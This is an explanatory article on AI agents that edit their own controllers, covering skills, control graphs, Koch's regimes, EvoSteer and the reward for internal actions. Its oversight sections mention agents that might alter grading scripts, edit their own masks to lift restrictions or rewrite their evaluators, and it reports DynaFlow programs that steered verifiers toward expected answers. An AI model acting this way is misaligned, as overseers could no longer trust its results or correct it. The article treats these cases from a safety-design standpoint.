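# Agents that edit their own controllers: how they learn to do it and what it means for prediction, goals and oversight

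## What it means for an agent to change its own controller

A self-modifying agent is a computer system that can change its own decision-making machinery as well as act on the outside world. Research groups now build such agents around large language models. An agent might write itself a new tool, reword its standing instructions, set up a helper agent or delete a step that kept wasting time, and then continue working with those changes in place. Simpler self-modifying agents, which edited tables of probabilities, date from the 1990s.

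An agent's controller is everything inside it that turns what it observes into what it does. A self-modifying agent can choose to change its controller as one of its actions, and it can learn from the results which changes are worth making. In ordinary machine learning, an engineer's training program changes the controller on a schedule the engineer sets.

### Agents, rewards and skills

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines an agent as something that acts, observes the results and uses them to adjust how it acts. A person travelling to a distant city fits this definition. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) opens with such a traveller, and the example can be extended to illustrate most of the basic vocabulary.

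At each step the traveller observes her situation (the time, the departure board, the money she has left) and picks an action. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. Reward is a number she receives after an action. Reaching the city might bring 10, and paying for a taxi −1. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds a good policy by trying actions and seeing what reward follows.

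A good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole trip, but later reward counts for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value of a situation *s* under a policy π is the expected sum

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

where each *r* is the reward at one step. With γ at 0.9, the 10 points for arriving count as 10 if they come on the next step, 9 if they come one step later, and about 3.9 if they come on the tenth.

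A traveller plans a journey in chunks, not muscle by muscle. She decides to go, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get to the airport. Calling a taxi involves finding a phone and dialling, and dialling involves moving a finger. Each chunk is a skill, a reusable piece of behaviour that runs over several steps and has its own stopping rule. Sutton and colleagues called such a skill an option and defined it by three parts: the situations in which it can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each situation. Their skill for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops when the door is open. Skills can call other skills, so they form a hierarchy. A control graph is a diagram of this hierarchy in which the nodes are skills or helper agents, and an edge runs from one node to another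 if the first may call or inform the second.

The controller of a language-model agent has two layers. One is the model, a very large set of numerical weights. The other is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model and which many engineers call the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that when the same model runs in different scaffolds, the way it most often fails, such as quitting before testing its work or looping on a failed command, varies with the scaffold rather than with the model family. An agent that can edit only its scaffold can therefore still change its behaviour a great deal.

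### External actions and three kinds of internal action

An external action, such as the traveller buying a ticket, changes the environment, while an internal action changes only the agent. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) makes the same distinction for language-model agents, between acting on an outside environment and acting on the agent's own memories. Internal actions come in three kinds, with quite different risks.

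Thinking is the mildest way for an agent to change its own controller, as when the traveller compares the train with the plane in her head. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines thinking as actions that earn no reward directly and don't change the outside world, but lead the agent to a course of action that earns more reward later. In the paper's mathematical model, the agent has a "thought state" alongside the state of the environment, and a thought action changes only the thought state.

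An agent can write information to memory for later use, as the traveller does by noting down the number of a reliable taxi firm. Hanna and Corrado point to work from 2001 in which Peshkin and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent actions for writing to a memory. The agent then received the memory's contents as input alongside its view of the environment. This gave it more information to act on, but writing a note did not by itself change the rule it used to choose actions.

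When an agent changes its controller, it changes how it chooses its actions. After one ruined trip, the traveller adds a step to her routine in which she checks for strikes before booking any train. This is a structural edit, an internal action that adds, removes, rewires or rewrites a part of the control graph. Language-model systems make such edits literally, as in *EvoSteer* (2026), whose orchestrator (the component that organises the other agents) can add an agent, an edge or a skill to a graph. An edit that stays in force after the task in which the agent made it is a persistent edit.

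*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a 2019 paper, describes a maze-running agent that can act on its surroundings, its working memory and its own policy. The agent sees only whether the four neighbouring squares are free, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Its instructions north, east, south and west move it through the maze, while others do arithmetic on the numbers in its working memory. Two more, incP and decP, raise or lower the probability that it will pick a particular instruction in future. That makes its policy a self-modifying policy, one whose available actions include changing that same policy. incP can also raise its own probability, so an early edit can change how the agent makes later edits.

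Memory and controller are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. "The taxi rank is behind the station" is a fact, but "Never take the last train", in the same notebook, works as a rule if the traveller consults the notebook before every trip. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* separates memory for events and facts from procedural memory, which holds the agent's code and the model's weights. According to the paper, writing to procedural memory is significantly riskier because it can easily introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies skills by function, distinguishing those that act on the task from those that act on the agent's own set-up, wherever the agent stores them. This test is probably safer, since a sentence in a memory file can redirect an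 agent as effectively as a new line of code.

### Koch's model: rules, mechanisms and criteria

Knowing that an agent edits its controller does not settle how deep the edit goes. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a model for people and machines alike, built from three ingredients. Functional rules shape what the system does, and they run from local habits up to control rules, which govern other rules. Modification mechanisms change rules. Evaluation criteria decide which changes are good ones. In symbols, the organisation of a system at time *t* is the triple (Φ, M, N), for rules, mechanisms and criteria, and a single change has the form

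$$R_j(t+1) = M_{i \to j}\left(R_j(t), N_t, W_t\right)$$

A mechanism takes the current rule, the current criterion and the state of the world *W*, and produces the next version of the rule. When a neural network is trained, the weights are the rule, the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights) is the mechanism, and the loss function (the formula that scores errors) is the criterion.

Koch then sorts systems into four regimes by the deepest thing that a change reaches.

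| Regime | What changes | What holds still meanwhile | A familiar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing; the system only acts | Rules, mechanisms and criteria | A vending machine, or any automaton with a fixed table of responses |
| Local | Low-level rules | The mechanism and the criterion | A neural network in training, if the optimiser counts as part of the system |
| Structural | Control rules, or the mechanisms that revise rules | The criterion | The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code |
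| Evaluative | The criterion | Some context for judging the change | A person whose preferences change; no uncontroversial artificial case |

Suppose the traveller leaves home five minutes earlier after every late arrival. Each new departure time is a local change. If she instead starts choosing her departure time from a month of records, she has replaced the mechanism, which is a structural change. If she decides that cheap travel now matters more than punctuality, she has changed the criterion.

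A local change and a structural change can look the same from outside, because both alter the system's behaviour. Koch proposes using transfer to tell them apart. After a local change, the system should go on learning in much the same way, whereas a structural change should alter how it learns across several new tasks.

Most of the agents that matter here belong to the structural regime. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its own variants and branches new ones from those that do well, but a fixed, handwritten step analyses past results and directs the next improvement. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too, by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that modifies agents into one program that can rewrite any part of itself. The program still could not change the criterion used to score its results.

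Koch finds no clear artificial example of the evaluative regime. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers, does not qualify because the developers govern the change. Human cases are also hard to establish. Someone may choose an experience knowing it will change their preferences in ways they cannot foresee, but Koch treats that as a limiting case rather than proof.

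Whether a system modifies itself depends on where one draws the boundary of the "self". A model trained by an outside program is modified but does not modify itself. If the boundary includes both the model and the optimiser, the same process counts as local self-modification. Koch asks researchers to state the boundary and keep to it, and adds that widening it does not make the original part any more self-modifying.

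Depth is also separate from whether the system represents what it is changing. A change is blind if the system makes it without such a representation, as in gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. It is reflexive if a representation of the target, or of the mechanism, helps to cause the change, as when a person thinks over a strategy and revises it. A system may also have a representation that it cannot use to make changes. For example, a detailed map of a person's own brain would not enable them to adjust a synapse. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a plausible reflexive case, in which a fixed language model reads evidence from records of its own runs and proposes limited edits to its harness. To confirm it on Koch's terms, researchers would have to show that the model's representation of its harness helps to cause the edits.

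Koch reports no experiments and concedes that a neat hierarchy of rules is an idealisation, since real systems can be tangled or distributed. The scheme is still useful because it distinguishes a small change to one probability from a rewrite of the machinery that makes all later changes. Both could be described as "the agent modifies itself", but they call for very different precautions.

### A subject without a settled name

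"Self-modifying hierarchy learning" is a fair description of the field but not an established term. Depending on the decade and the community, researchers have written about self-modifying policies, self-referential learning, metacognitive self-modification, self-evolving agents or self-improving harnesses. Ren and colleagues call the terminology highly fragmented and complain that the different labels make it hard to see how similar the mechanisms are.

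Research on agents that change their own controllers draws on three lines of work. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, a neural network that could analyse and modify its own weights, including the weights that did the modifying. One branch of the subject takes its name from *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997). In the same year Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, treated learning algorithms as ordinary, time-consuming actions that may also change the policy, and used a "success-story algorithm" to undo changes that had not helped. Hierarchical reinforcement learning developed in parallel and centred on skills of the kind that Sutton and colleagues formalised. Klissarov,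 Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that it is still not clear what counts as good structure in that field.

Research on language-model agents is the youngest line of this work and has moved fastest. In 2023 *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* identified no language agent that learned new procedures for its own learning or decision-making. By 2026 *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveyed a family of such agents, including Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a coding agent that edits its entire codebase. Shah and Kathrotia describe the shift as a series of generations in which engineers first tuned harnesses by hand, then let programs search over prompts and workflows, and now let agents or outside optimisers rewrite the running code. Zhang and colleagues report that improvements in how their agents improve themselves carried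 over from one domain to another, but say that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Prediction, goals and oversight

A test of such an agent covers only the controller it had on the day of the test. Predicting what the agent will do afterwards depends on its reachable set, which is all the controllers it could reach through the edits open to it. Koch raises a related puzzle about identity. Once mechanisms and criteria can change too, it is unclear what has to stay constant for the later system to count as the one that was tested.

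Whether an agent keeps its goals when it edits its controller depends partly on whether it can also change its evaluator, the source of the score used to accept or reject its edits. An agent that cannot change its evaluator cannot rewrite that standard, though it may still learn to satisfy it in unwelcome ways. For an agent that can, Koch identifies a circularity. If the agent uses its old criterion to approve a new one, the old criterion still governs its choices, and if it uses something else, that needs its own justification. Formal models of goal change examine whether an agent would want to make such an edit at all.

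Damage to a single skill is usually a local problem, but damage to the mechanism that revises skills can also impair the agent's ability to detect and correct later mistakes. Human oversight therefore relies on the fixed core, the parts that no available edit can change. Shah and Kathrotia would put grading scripts and logs there, in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, so that an optimiser cannot pass its tests by altering them. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the fixed parts were the underlying language model, the evaluation procedure and the rule for choosing which variants to build on. Zhang and colleagues have also run preliminary trials in which the agents modify that rule.

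## Writing the controller as a graph the agent can edit

An agent that answers research questions might have three parts. Search looks up facts, Solve uses them to draft an answer, and Check looks for mistakes in the draft. As a control graph, the agent is a line of three nodes, Search → Solve → Check. If Check finds a mistake, it can't send its report to another node, so the agent can only submit the faulty draft or give up. A structural edit that adds an edge from Check back to Solve would fix this by letting Solve try again using the report.

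Coding agents can benefit from the same kind of change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending a failing test back to the stage that located the bug, which lets the agent reconsider a decision that a fixed repair loop would not revisit. How easily an agent can make such an edit, and a person can spot it afterwards, depends on how the designers represented the controller. Most have used a table of instruction probabilities, a set of skills that call one another, a typed graph of sub-agents, or ordinary source code.

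### The same edit in four representations

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote their self-modifying policies as tables. Each row stands for a point in the agent's program and lists the probability of every instruction that could come next. For example, the row for "Check has just finished" might give 0.90 to stopping, 0.05 to running Solve and 0.05 to running Search. One edit might double the entry for Solve to 0.10 and shrink the others to about 0.853 and 0.047, so that the row still adds up to 1. This slightly strengthens the edge from Check to Solve. Edits this small cannot make the table invalid, but the agent needs many of them to build a dependable loop, and a person reading the table sees only small changes in the numbers.

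Skills give an edit something larger to work on. Formally, the three parts of an option make up a triple

$$\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle, \qquad I \subseteq S, \quad \pi: S \times A \to [0,1], \quad \beta: S^{+} \to [0,1]$$

where *S* is the set of situations, *A* the set of single actions, and *S*⁺ is *S* plus the end of the episode. The skill may start only in a situation in *I*, picks action *a* in situation *s* with probability π(*s*, *a*), and stops on reaching situation *s′* with probability β(*s′*). Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. *I* contains the situations in which the charger is in sight, and β is 1 once the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger. A single action is the special case that always stops after one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among skills and single actions in the same way.

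The agent can edit each part of the triple. Suppose the designers let Solve start only when search results have arrived and no draft exists. Widening *I* to include situations where a failed check is waiting would let the agent run Solve again, which creates the missing edge. Changing β would alter how long Solve runs.

Skills can make behaviour much easier to follow. Klissarov and colleagues compare the forces at a robot's joints, which mean little to an observer, with a plan such as "reach the stairs". They also note that a bad hierarchy can limit the agent, as when a ready-made door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Discovering a hierarchy can take more experience than solving the task without one, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent will reuse its skills. Skills can also make monitoring harder. Sutton and colleagues point out that skills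 for picking up an object and putting it down may require different actions in the same situation, so an observer has to know which skill is running to predict what comes next.

In a typed graph, each node is a whole sub-agent, usually a language model with a role. The types restrict what the agent may add and how it may connect the parts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts sub-agents with options, which designers usually define in advance. Sub-agents write to one another, call tools and return summaries. In Zhang's formal model, creating and removing agents are actions, so the set of agents can grow or shrink.

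Adding the edge from Check to Solve takes one edit in such a graph, and a person can see the result in the diagram. But some graph formats, such as the one in *FlowMAS* (2026), don't allow loops, and this edge would create one. A designer using that format would have to add a second Solve node after Check, then perhaps a second Check, and the number of copies would fix the number of retries in advance.

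Source code allows any of this. The loop is one line that repeats Solve and Check until the draft passes, and an edit may change a single character or the whole program. In *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the main agent is a language model that can write a JavaScript program for each question. The program specifies which sub-agents to call, in what order, and which earlier outputs each one receives.

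Li and colleagues first tested a model they had not trained to write its own programs. When it had to work through such programs, it was less accurate on five of six benchmarks than when it answered directly. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. It rose only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and there the programs had web search while the direct answers did not. The researchers then trained the main agent on 2,257 examples from a teacher model, followed by 712 that had passed a quality screen. After training, overall accuracy rose from 75.9% to 88.1% when the agent had to write a program. When it could choose, it wrote no program for 47% of the questions and still scored 87.9%.

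The quality screen looked for faults that a syntax checker would miss and that may not stop a program from running. In some programs, the main agent had presented its own guess to the sub-agents as established fact, or had steered a verifier towards the answer it expected. Others lost information between stages. Even when a Check node is in the right place, someone has to read its instructions to know whether it checks anything.

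Graphs and code also overlap. AFlow, an automated method for designing workflows, stores each workflow as an executable Python class with separate prompt templates, according to *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026). *HierFlow* (2026) lists AFlow as a search through code, whereas *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026) describes it as a search over typed operator graphs. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the file is Python and its building blocks are reusable operators. When judging the agent, the list of permitted edits matters more than the file format.

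| Representation | What one edit is | How fine it is | How readable the result is | Adding the Check-to-Solve edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probabilities | A change to one probability | Very fine | Poor; the structure is implicit in many numbers | Many small increases |
| Skills | A change to a start condition, policy or stopping rule, or a new skill | Medium | Good if the skills have clear meanings | Widen the situations in which Solve may start |
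| Typed graph | A node, edge or attached skill | Coarse | Good for structure; roles and prompts still need reading | One edit, if the format allows loops |
| Source code | Any change to the text | From one character to everything | Varies with the length and quality of the code | One loop statement |

*HierFlow* describes a similar trade-off for automated design. Code can express more than a bare graph but is harder to search, while handcrafted formats are easier to search than either but less flexible. Much of the difficulty comes from invalid candidates. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* notes that if most candidate workflows are broken or incoherent, searching by trial and error quickly becomes impractical. Types rule out many of the broken candidates before they are run.

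### A team that changes while it works

*EvoSteer* shows in detail how an agent can edit a typed graph. The paper defines the graph as

$$G = (V, E, o), \qquad v_i = (c_i, K_i), \qquad e_{ij} = (v_i, v_j, p_{ij})$$

Each node *v* in *V* is a sub-agent with a role *c*, such as planner, and a set *K* of attached skills, which here are written procedures. Each edge in *E* runs from one sub-agent to another and carries a protocol *p* that determines whether and how the first sub-agent's result revises the second's. The node *o* supplies the final answer. The graph may contain loops, as in the paper's opening illustration, where an orchestrator routes a checker's report back to a solver.

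The orchestrator starts every task with an empty team and has seven possible moves:

- **Add agent** creates a sub-agent with a role from a fixed catalogue.
- **Add edge** connects two sub-agents.
- **Bind skill** attaches a procedure to a sub-agent.
- **Set output** chooses whose answer counts.
- **Rerun agent** makes a sub-agent try again.
- **Drop agent** removes a sub-agent.
- **Stop** ends the task and submits the answer.

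Rerunning and stopping don't change the graph, so only the other five are structural edits. None of the seven can delete an edge while keeping both of its nodes, so to remove a bad link between Check and Solve, the orchestrator would have to drop one of those nodes.

Before each move, a mask determines which options are legal based on the current graph, the available roles and skill slots, the output modes and the remaining budget. For example, it rules out rerunning an agent that doesn't exist. The orchestrator is a language model that writes its move as a tool call, and the mask limits which pieces of text it can produce at each point. An illegal edit therefore has zero probability, so the model doesn't have to learn to avoid it.

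The system executes each edit before the orchestrator chooses the next. If the orchestrator adds an agent, that agent runs immediately. Its output joins the history, along with 30 measurements such as team size, whether the agents agreed and how much budget they have used. A small network estimates the final score from these measurements and the type of task, and the orchestrator also sees this estimate.

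In one recorded run, the task was to write a function that counts how many of three integers are equal, and the only visible test was that (1, 1, 1) should give 3. The orchestrator had 15 legal moves and added a planner, then reran the planner's plan. Next it bound a skill for writing short Python functions, and the planner produced tidy code that passed the visible test but was wrong, because it counted equal pairs and so returned 1 for (1, 2, 2) instead of 2. The estimated score then fell from 0.569 to 0.353. The orchestrator could have output this code, but it reran the agent, and the second version passed all the hidden tests.

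The estimate had dropped even though the small network never reads the code. The run also shows that a person can't always tell what a node does from its role label. The final team was a single node called "planner", whose role instructions told it not to solve the task, but it wrote the submitted program because the skill had overridden the role.

The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, for both the orchestrator and the sub-agents. Training changed only weights added to the orchestrator, using a loss that gives each edit its own share of the credit. The twelve benchmarks cover question answering, mathematics, coding and interactive tasks. Six supplied the training tasks, and the other six were used only for testing. *EvoSteer* beat every other method tested on all twelve, by 8.67 points on the 2026 AIME but by only 0.78 on a set of hard mathematics problems where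 the base model already did well.

Much of the total gain on the first six benchmarks comes from tools rather than from editing the graph. The base model averages 54.5 points when it answers directly, and a single agent with tools averages 71.4. The graph system averages 75.5 with an untrained orchestrator, only about four points more, and 87.8 with a trained one. The best design with a team fixed before work starts, a workflow found by searching on the training tasks, averages 77.6.

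The ablations, which removed one feature at a time, give more direct evidence. Making the agent build the whole graph before running any of it lowered the average score on the same six benchmarks by 5.69 points, and masking the rerun and drop moves lowered it by 3.57. The effect was larger on SWE-Bench Verified, a held-out set of real software bugs. The full system solved 42.5% of them, but with either restriction it solved only about 31% or 32%. Repair probably matters more in long tasks because an early mistake can spoil a lot of later work.

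*EvoSteer* also reports that 84.2% of edits immediately raised the graded score of the team's current answer and 6.6% lowered it, which leaves about 9% with no effect. These figures compare the answers just before and just after each edit, so they don't show whether a different edit would have done better, and they miss delayed benefits. In the counting task, for example, the team had a wrong answer after the orchestrator bound the skill, but the successful rerun followed that skill's advice.

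These structural edits last for one task, after which the team disappears. From training, the orchestrator keeps only its learned policy and a library of skills that have passed a statistical test, and both stay fixed during evaluation. The results are good evidence that an agent can repair its controller in the middle of a task, but they don't cover persistent edits that accumulate over months.

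### Choosing behaviours inside a frozen network

An agent can also learn to direct its behaviour at a lower level than prompts and sub-agents. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) works with a neural network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. The researchers first trained networks to predict the next move of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a given order, either by moving on a grid or by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The training data did not mark where an expert was heading, but in the grid world a simple classifier could identify the current destination from the activations.

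The researchers then froze the network's weights and attached a second network, the metacontroller, near the middle layers. At each step *t* it produces a matrix *U* that shifts the activations *e*:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t$$

One matrix might send the robot towards blue and another towards red. The paper calls each matrix an internal controller, a narrower use of the word than the one here. The metacontroller makes the matrix from a short code *z*, and a gate β, with values between 0 and 1, determines how far a newly proposed code *z̃* replaces the old one:

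$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot \left(\tilde{z}_t - z_{t-1}\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The current behaviour continues when the gate is near 0 and gives way to a new one when it is near 1, so the gate does the job of an option's stopping rule. Training used no labels for when to switch, but the trained gate opened almost exactly when the expert changed destination.

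In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained a new policy to choose codes. The policy earned a reward only for completing a whole sequence of destinations, and these sequences were longer than those in earlier training and came in new orders. Sampling individual moves from the original network succeeded about once in a million tries, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to get started. The policy that chose codes reached a high success rate, while all the alternatives in the comparison failed to learn within a million episodes.

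This method selects among learned controllers without rewriting the network. A matrix changes the activations only while the metacontroller applies it. During the last stage, reinforcement changes only which code the policy picks, while the network's weights, the gate's parameters and the procedure that turns codes into matrices stay fixed. The codes are continuous, so the policy may find one that never came up in earlier training, but it cannot go beyond the behaviours that the fixed procedure can produce. An agent built this way could learn to run Solve again after Check, but it could not give itself a new version of Solve.

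Freezing the network was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the gate usually opened once at the start and never again, and the later reinforcement learning hardly ever succeeded. They caution that their tasks were built from clear subgoals, which may partly explain the size of the advantage. The result still gives designers a practical reason to keep the lower layer fixed while a higher one learns to use it. The drawback is that a code is a list of numbers, so a person needs further experiments to find out what it does.

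### What to leave in the fixed core

The rules that determine which edits are legal belong in the fixed core. If an agent could edit its own mask, it could then remove every other restriction. Permissions need the same protection. In *EvoSteer*, the role catalogue specifies which tools each role may use, so adding an agent cannot give the team a permission that the catalogue lacks. However, the team can never include a role that its designers did not foresee. If the controller is free-form source code, the agent can invent roles, and the runtime that executes the program has to enforce the restrictions.

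Loops need a limit that the agent cannot raise. If Check never passes, the new edge could keep Solve running forever. EvoSteer caps each task at 98,304 tokens, 50 tool calls and ten minutes.

A mask can also enforce a safety rule if someone writes the rule down. EvoSteer treats the choice of output as an ordinary edit, and in the counting task it submitted code that no second agent had reviewed. A designer who wants every answer checked could use the mask to block stopping until Check has passed the latest draft. The designer would also have to lock Check's instructions, because a main agent may often tell its verifier what to find. The agent could then no longer improve Check, so the designer would have to do it.

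The agent should also be unable to edit the record of what happened. If every edit takes effect immediately, a half-built team may already be acting on the world, and removing a sub-agent does not undo what it did, such as sending emails. A graph of the current team would no longer show that the sub-agent had existed. Zhang therefore proposes recording the run as a graph of events, such as the creation of an agent, a message or a tool call. EvoSteer likewise keeps the full history of a task, even if the team returns to an earlier structure.

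Zhang also argues for treating the scaffold as fixed while a model trains, because the scaffold determines what the model sees and which actions it can take. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold after training therefore runs its model in conditions that training did not cover.

Larger teams take more compute to train and more effort to inspect. Zhang estimates the resources used in one run by adding up the tokens and tool calls of every sub-agent, plus the orchestrator's own work. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has reported teams of up to 300 sub-agents taking 4,000 coordinated steps. A training method that compares eight attempts at each task needs eight times as many runs. EvoSteer's training was far smaller, using about 96 GPU-hours and 1.6 billion tokens.

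The number of possible graphs grows much faster than the number of nodes. Three nodes allow six directed edges between different nodes, which gives 64 possible wirings, and a person could review them all. Ten nodes allow 90 edges and about 10²⁷ wirings. Forbidding loops reduces the 64 wirings to 25, but it also rules out the edge from Check back to Solve.

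## Rewarding actions that change only the agent

An agent gets no immediate reward for adding an edge from Check back to Solve, because the edit neither answers the question nor changes the outside world. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach an agent to make such edits only by crediting them for the better answers they lead to later. Assigning this credit is difficult because the reward comes late and usually depends on several edits.

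### When thinking pays

Hanna and Corrado study the simplest case, an agent whose internal actions change only its line of thought. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of an agent that takes actions in a series of situations and collects rewards. Their extension, the thought MDP, adds a set of thought states *T*, a set of thought actions *C* and a rule that determines which thought state follows each thought action. The policy becomes

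$$\pi : S \times T \to \Delta(A \cup C)$$

where Δ stands for a probability distribution. Given the situation *s* and the thought state τ, the policy assigns a probability to every environment action in *A* and every thought action in *C*, and the agent takes one action per step. Environment actions leave τ alone, and thought actions, as before, change only τ and earn nothing. The discount factor applies at every step, so thinking costs time.

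Hanna and Corrado assume in their model that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent could think just to put off a penalty. If every available action ended the task with a reward of −1 and the discount factor were 0.9, an agent that thought for ten steps first would reduce the discounted penalty to −0.35, and an agent that thought forever would never receive it. A designer who penalises wrong answers could give a self-editing agent the same reason to keep editing its controller, unless a budget or a penalty for each edit discouraged delay. Hanna and Corrado also assume that thought actions have predictable effects and that the agent can reach some positive reward from every situation.

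Under these assumptions, the best possible policy never thinks. A policy that thinks for *k* steps and then acts gets only γᵏ times what it would get by acting the same way at once. Thinking can emerge only while the policy is still imperfect, and only if it already behaves better in some thought states than in others. A round of policy improvement selects a thought action leading from τ to τ′ only if

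$$\gamma\, v_{\pi}(s, \tau') > \max_{a \in A} q_{\pi}(s, \tau, a)$$

The left side is the discounted value of continuing from the new thought state. The right side is the value of taking the best environment action now and then following the current policy.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and two thought states. The starting policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch to the better thought state before walking. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal from nearby positions and switches only from farther away. After ten rounds, it never switches, because the policy has become good in both thought states.

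The starting policy matters because thinking, in this model, triggers behaviour that the agent already has. To test this idea, a network first learned to imitate an agent that wandered between two corners of a small grid and output "A" or "B" whenever it picked a destination. The network was then rewarded only for visiting the lower-right corner followed by the upper-left. The letters had no effect on the grid, but a network that could still output them learned much faster than one that could not. The trained agent would output "A", walk to the lower right, output "B" and walk to the upper left. Networks without the earlier training learned nothing, with or without the letters.

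Language models also seem to have the kind of starting policy that the theory requires. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add four-digit numbers, with or without intermediate sums in the prompt. All 11 were more accurate with the sums, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 5% to 96%. However, the researchers made the task easier by supplying correct intermediate sums, which left the model only one addition to do. The test shows that a better thought state leads to better answers, but a model may not reach that state unaided.

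Unlike thoughts in a thought MDP, structural edits can change which actions are available to the agent. In a thought MDP, the same environment actions are available in every thought state, so a perfect policy can skip the thinking. But an agent with no search tool cannot look anything up, however good its policy is, so even the best policy may need to make an edit that adds the tool.

### How many edits are worth the delay

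Discounting limits how much editing is worthwhile. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and each edit takes one step. The agent expects 0.5 from acting now, or 0.8 from acting with a better controller that takes *k* edits to build. Editing pays if

$$0.8 \times 0.9^{k} > 0.5$$

The value is 0.72 after one edit, 0.648 after two, 0.583 after three and 0.525 after four, all more than the agent would get by acting immediately. After five edits it falls to 0.472, which is less.

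An agent may still fail to learn a worthwhile sequence of edits. If all the improvement comes with the fourth edit, the first three look useless on their own. An agent that makes one of them and then acts gets 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A learner that could calculate exact values would work backwards from the fourth edit and reach the first after four rounds of improvement. But an agent that learns by trial has to find the whole sequence by chance. If it picks the right edit 5% of the time at each step, it will make all four about once in 160,000 attempts.

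The sum changes when the edits persist. Suppose the agent faces *N* tasks that arrive on their own schedule, such as one request a day, so that editing delays only the first, and score each task separately. Without edits the agent expects 0.5*N*. If it makes *k* persistent edits during the first task, it expects

$$0.8 \times 0.9^{k} + 0.8\,(N - 1)$$

With two tasks, making up to 13 edits is worthwhile. With three or more tasks, any number of edits is worthwhile, because the improvement on the later tasks outweighs even the complete loss of the first.

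When an agent is working through a backlog, however, each edit delays every later reward as well as the first, so the limit goes back to four. It still helps if the edits persist, because otherwise the agent would have to repeat them for every task.

The harm from an edit can also persist. Suppose an edit raises the value of the current task from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers the value of every later task from 0.5 to 0.45. After the one-step delay, the agent gains 0.22 on the current task but loses 0.05 on each later one, so by the fifth later task it is worse off overall. A training method that scored only the current task would reinforce this edit. The success-story algorithm of the 1990s avoids this by evaluating edits on the reward per unit of time that follows them.

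### Sharing one reward among many edits

In the run described earlier, EvoSteer's orchestrator made six moves to produce code that counts equal numbers, and it received one reward at the end. The rerun that fixed the code deserves much of the credit. An earlier rerun only produced another misguided plan and probably deserves none, but many training methods would reinforce both reruns equally.

Zhang calls this problem credit diffusion and warns that a final reward may not be enough to tell whether creating a particular sub-agent helped. Finer-grained methods are uncommon. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, eight give the orchestrator its own learning signal and only two give one to individual messages. None of the 84 explicitly trains the decision to stop, but EvoSteer trains it along with its other moves.

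A low score is also ambiguous. The orchestrator may have organised the team badly, or the task may have been too hard for any team. *EvoSteer* addresses both problems with a loss called anchored trajectory balance, which compares the orchestrator with a frozen reference, the same base model without the added training. The training target is a version of the reference that favours successful runs. It multiplies each run's probability under the reference by a weight

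$$R = 1 + (e^{\beta} - 1)\,r$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the final score, between 0 and 1. With β set to 2, as in the experiments, a full success has a weight of about 7.4 and a complete failure has a weight of 1. If the reference solves a task half the time, the target solves it 88% of the time.

The loss then checks every stretch of a run against this target. For the stretch from state *sᵢ* to state *sⱼ*, the residual is

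$$\delta_{i:j} = \tilde{u}(s_i) + \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \Delta\ell_t - \tilde{u}(s_j), \qquad \Delta\ell_t = \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \rho(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Δℓ compares how likely the trained orchestrator π is to make a move with how likely the reference ρ is to make it. *ũ* estimates how promising a state is, on the same logarithmic scale as the weights. At the end of the run, the log of the actual weight replaces the estimate. Training pushes all the residuals towards zero. For a single move, a residual of zero means that the orchestrator favours the move, relative to the reference, by exactly as much as the move raised *ũ*.

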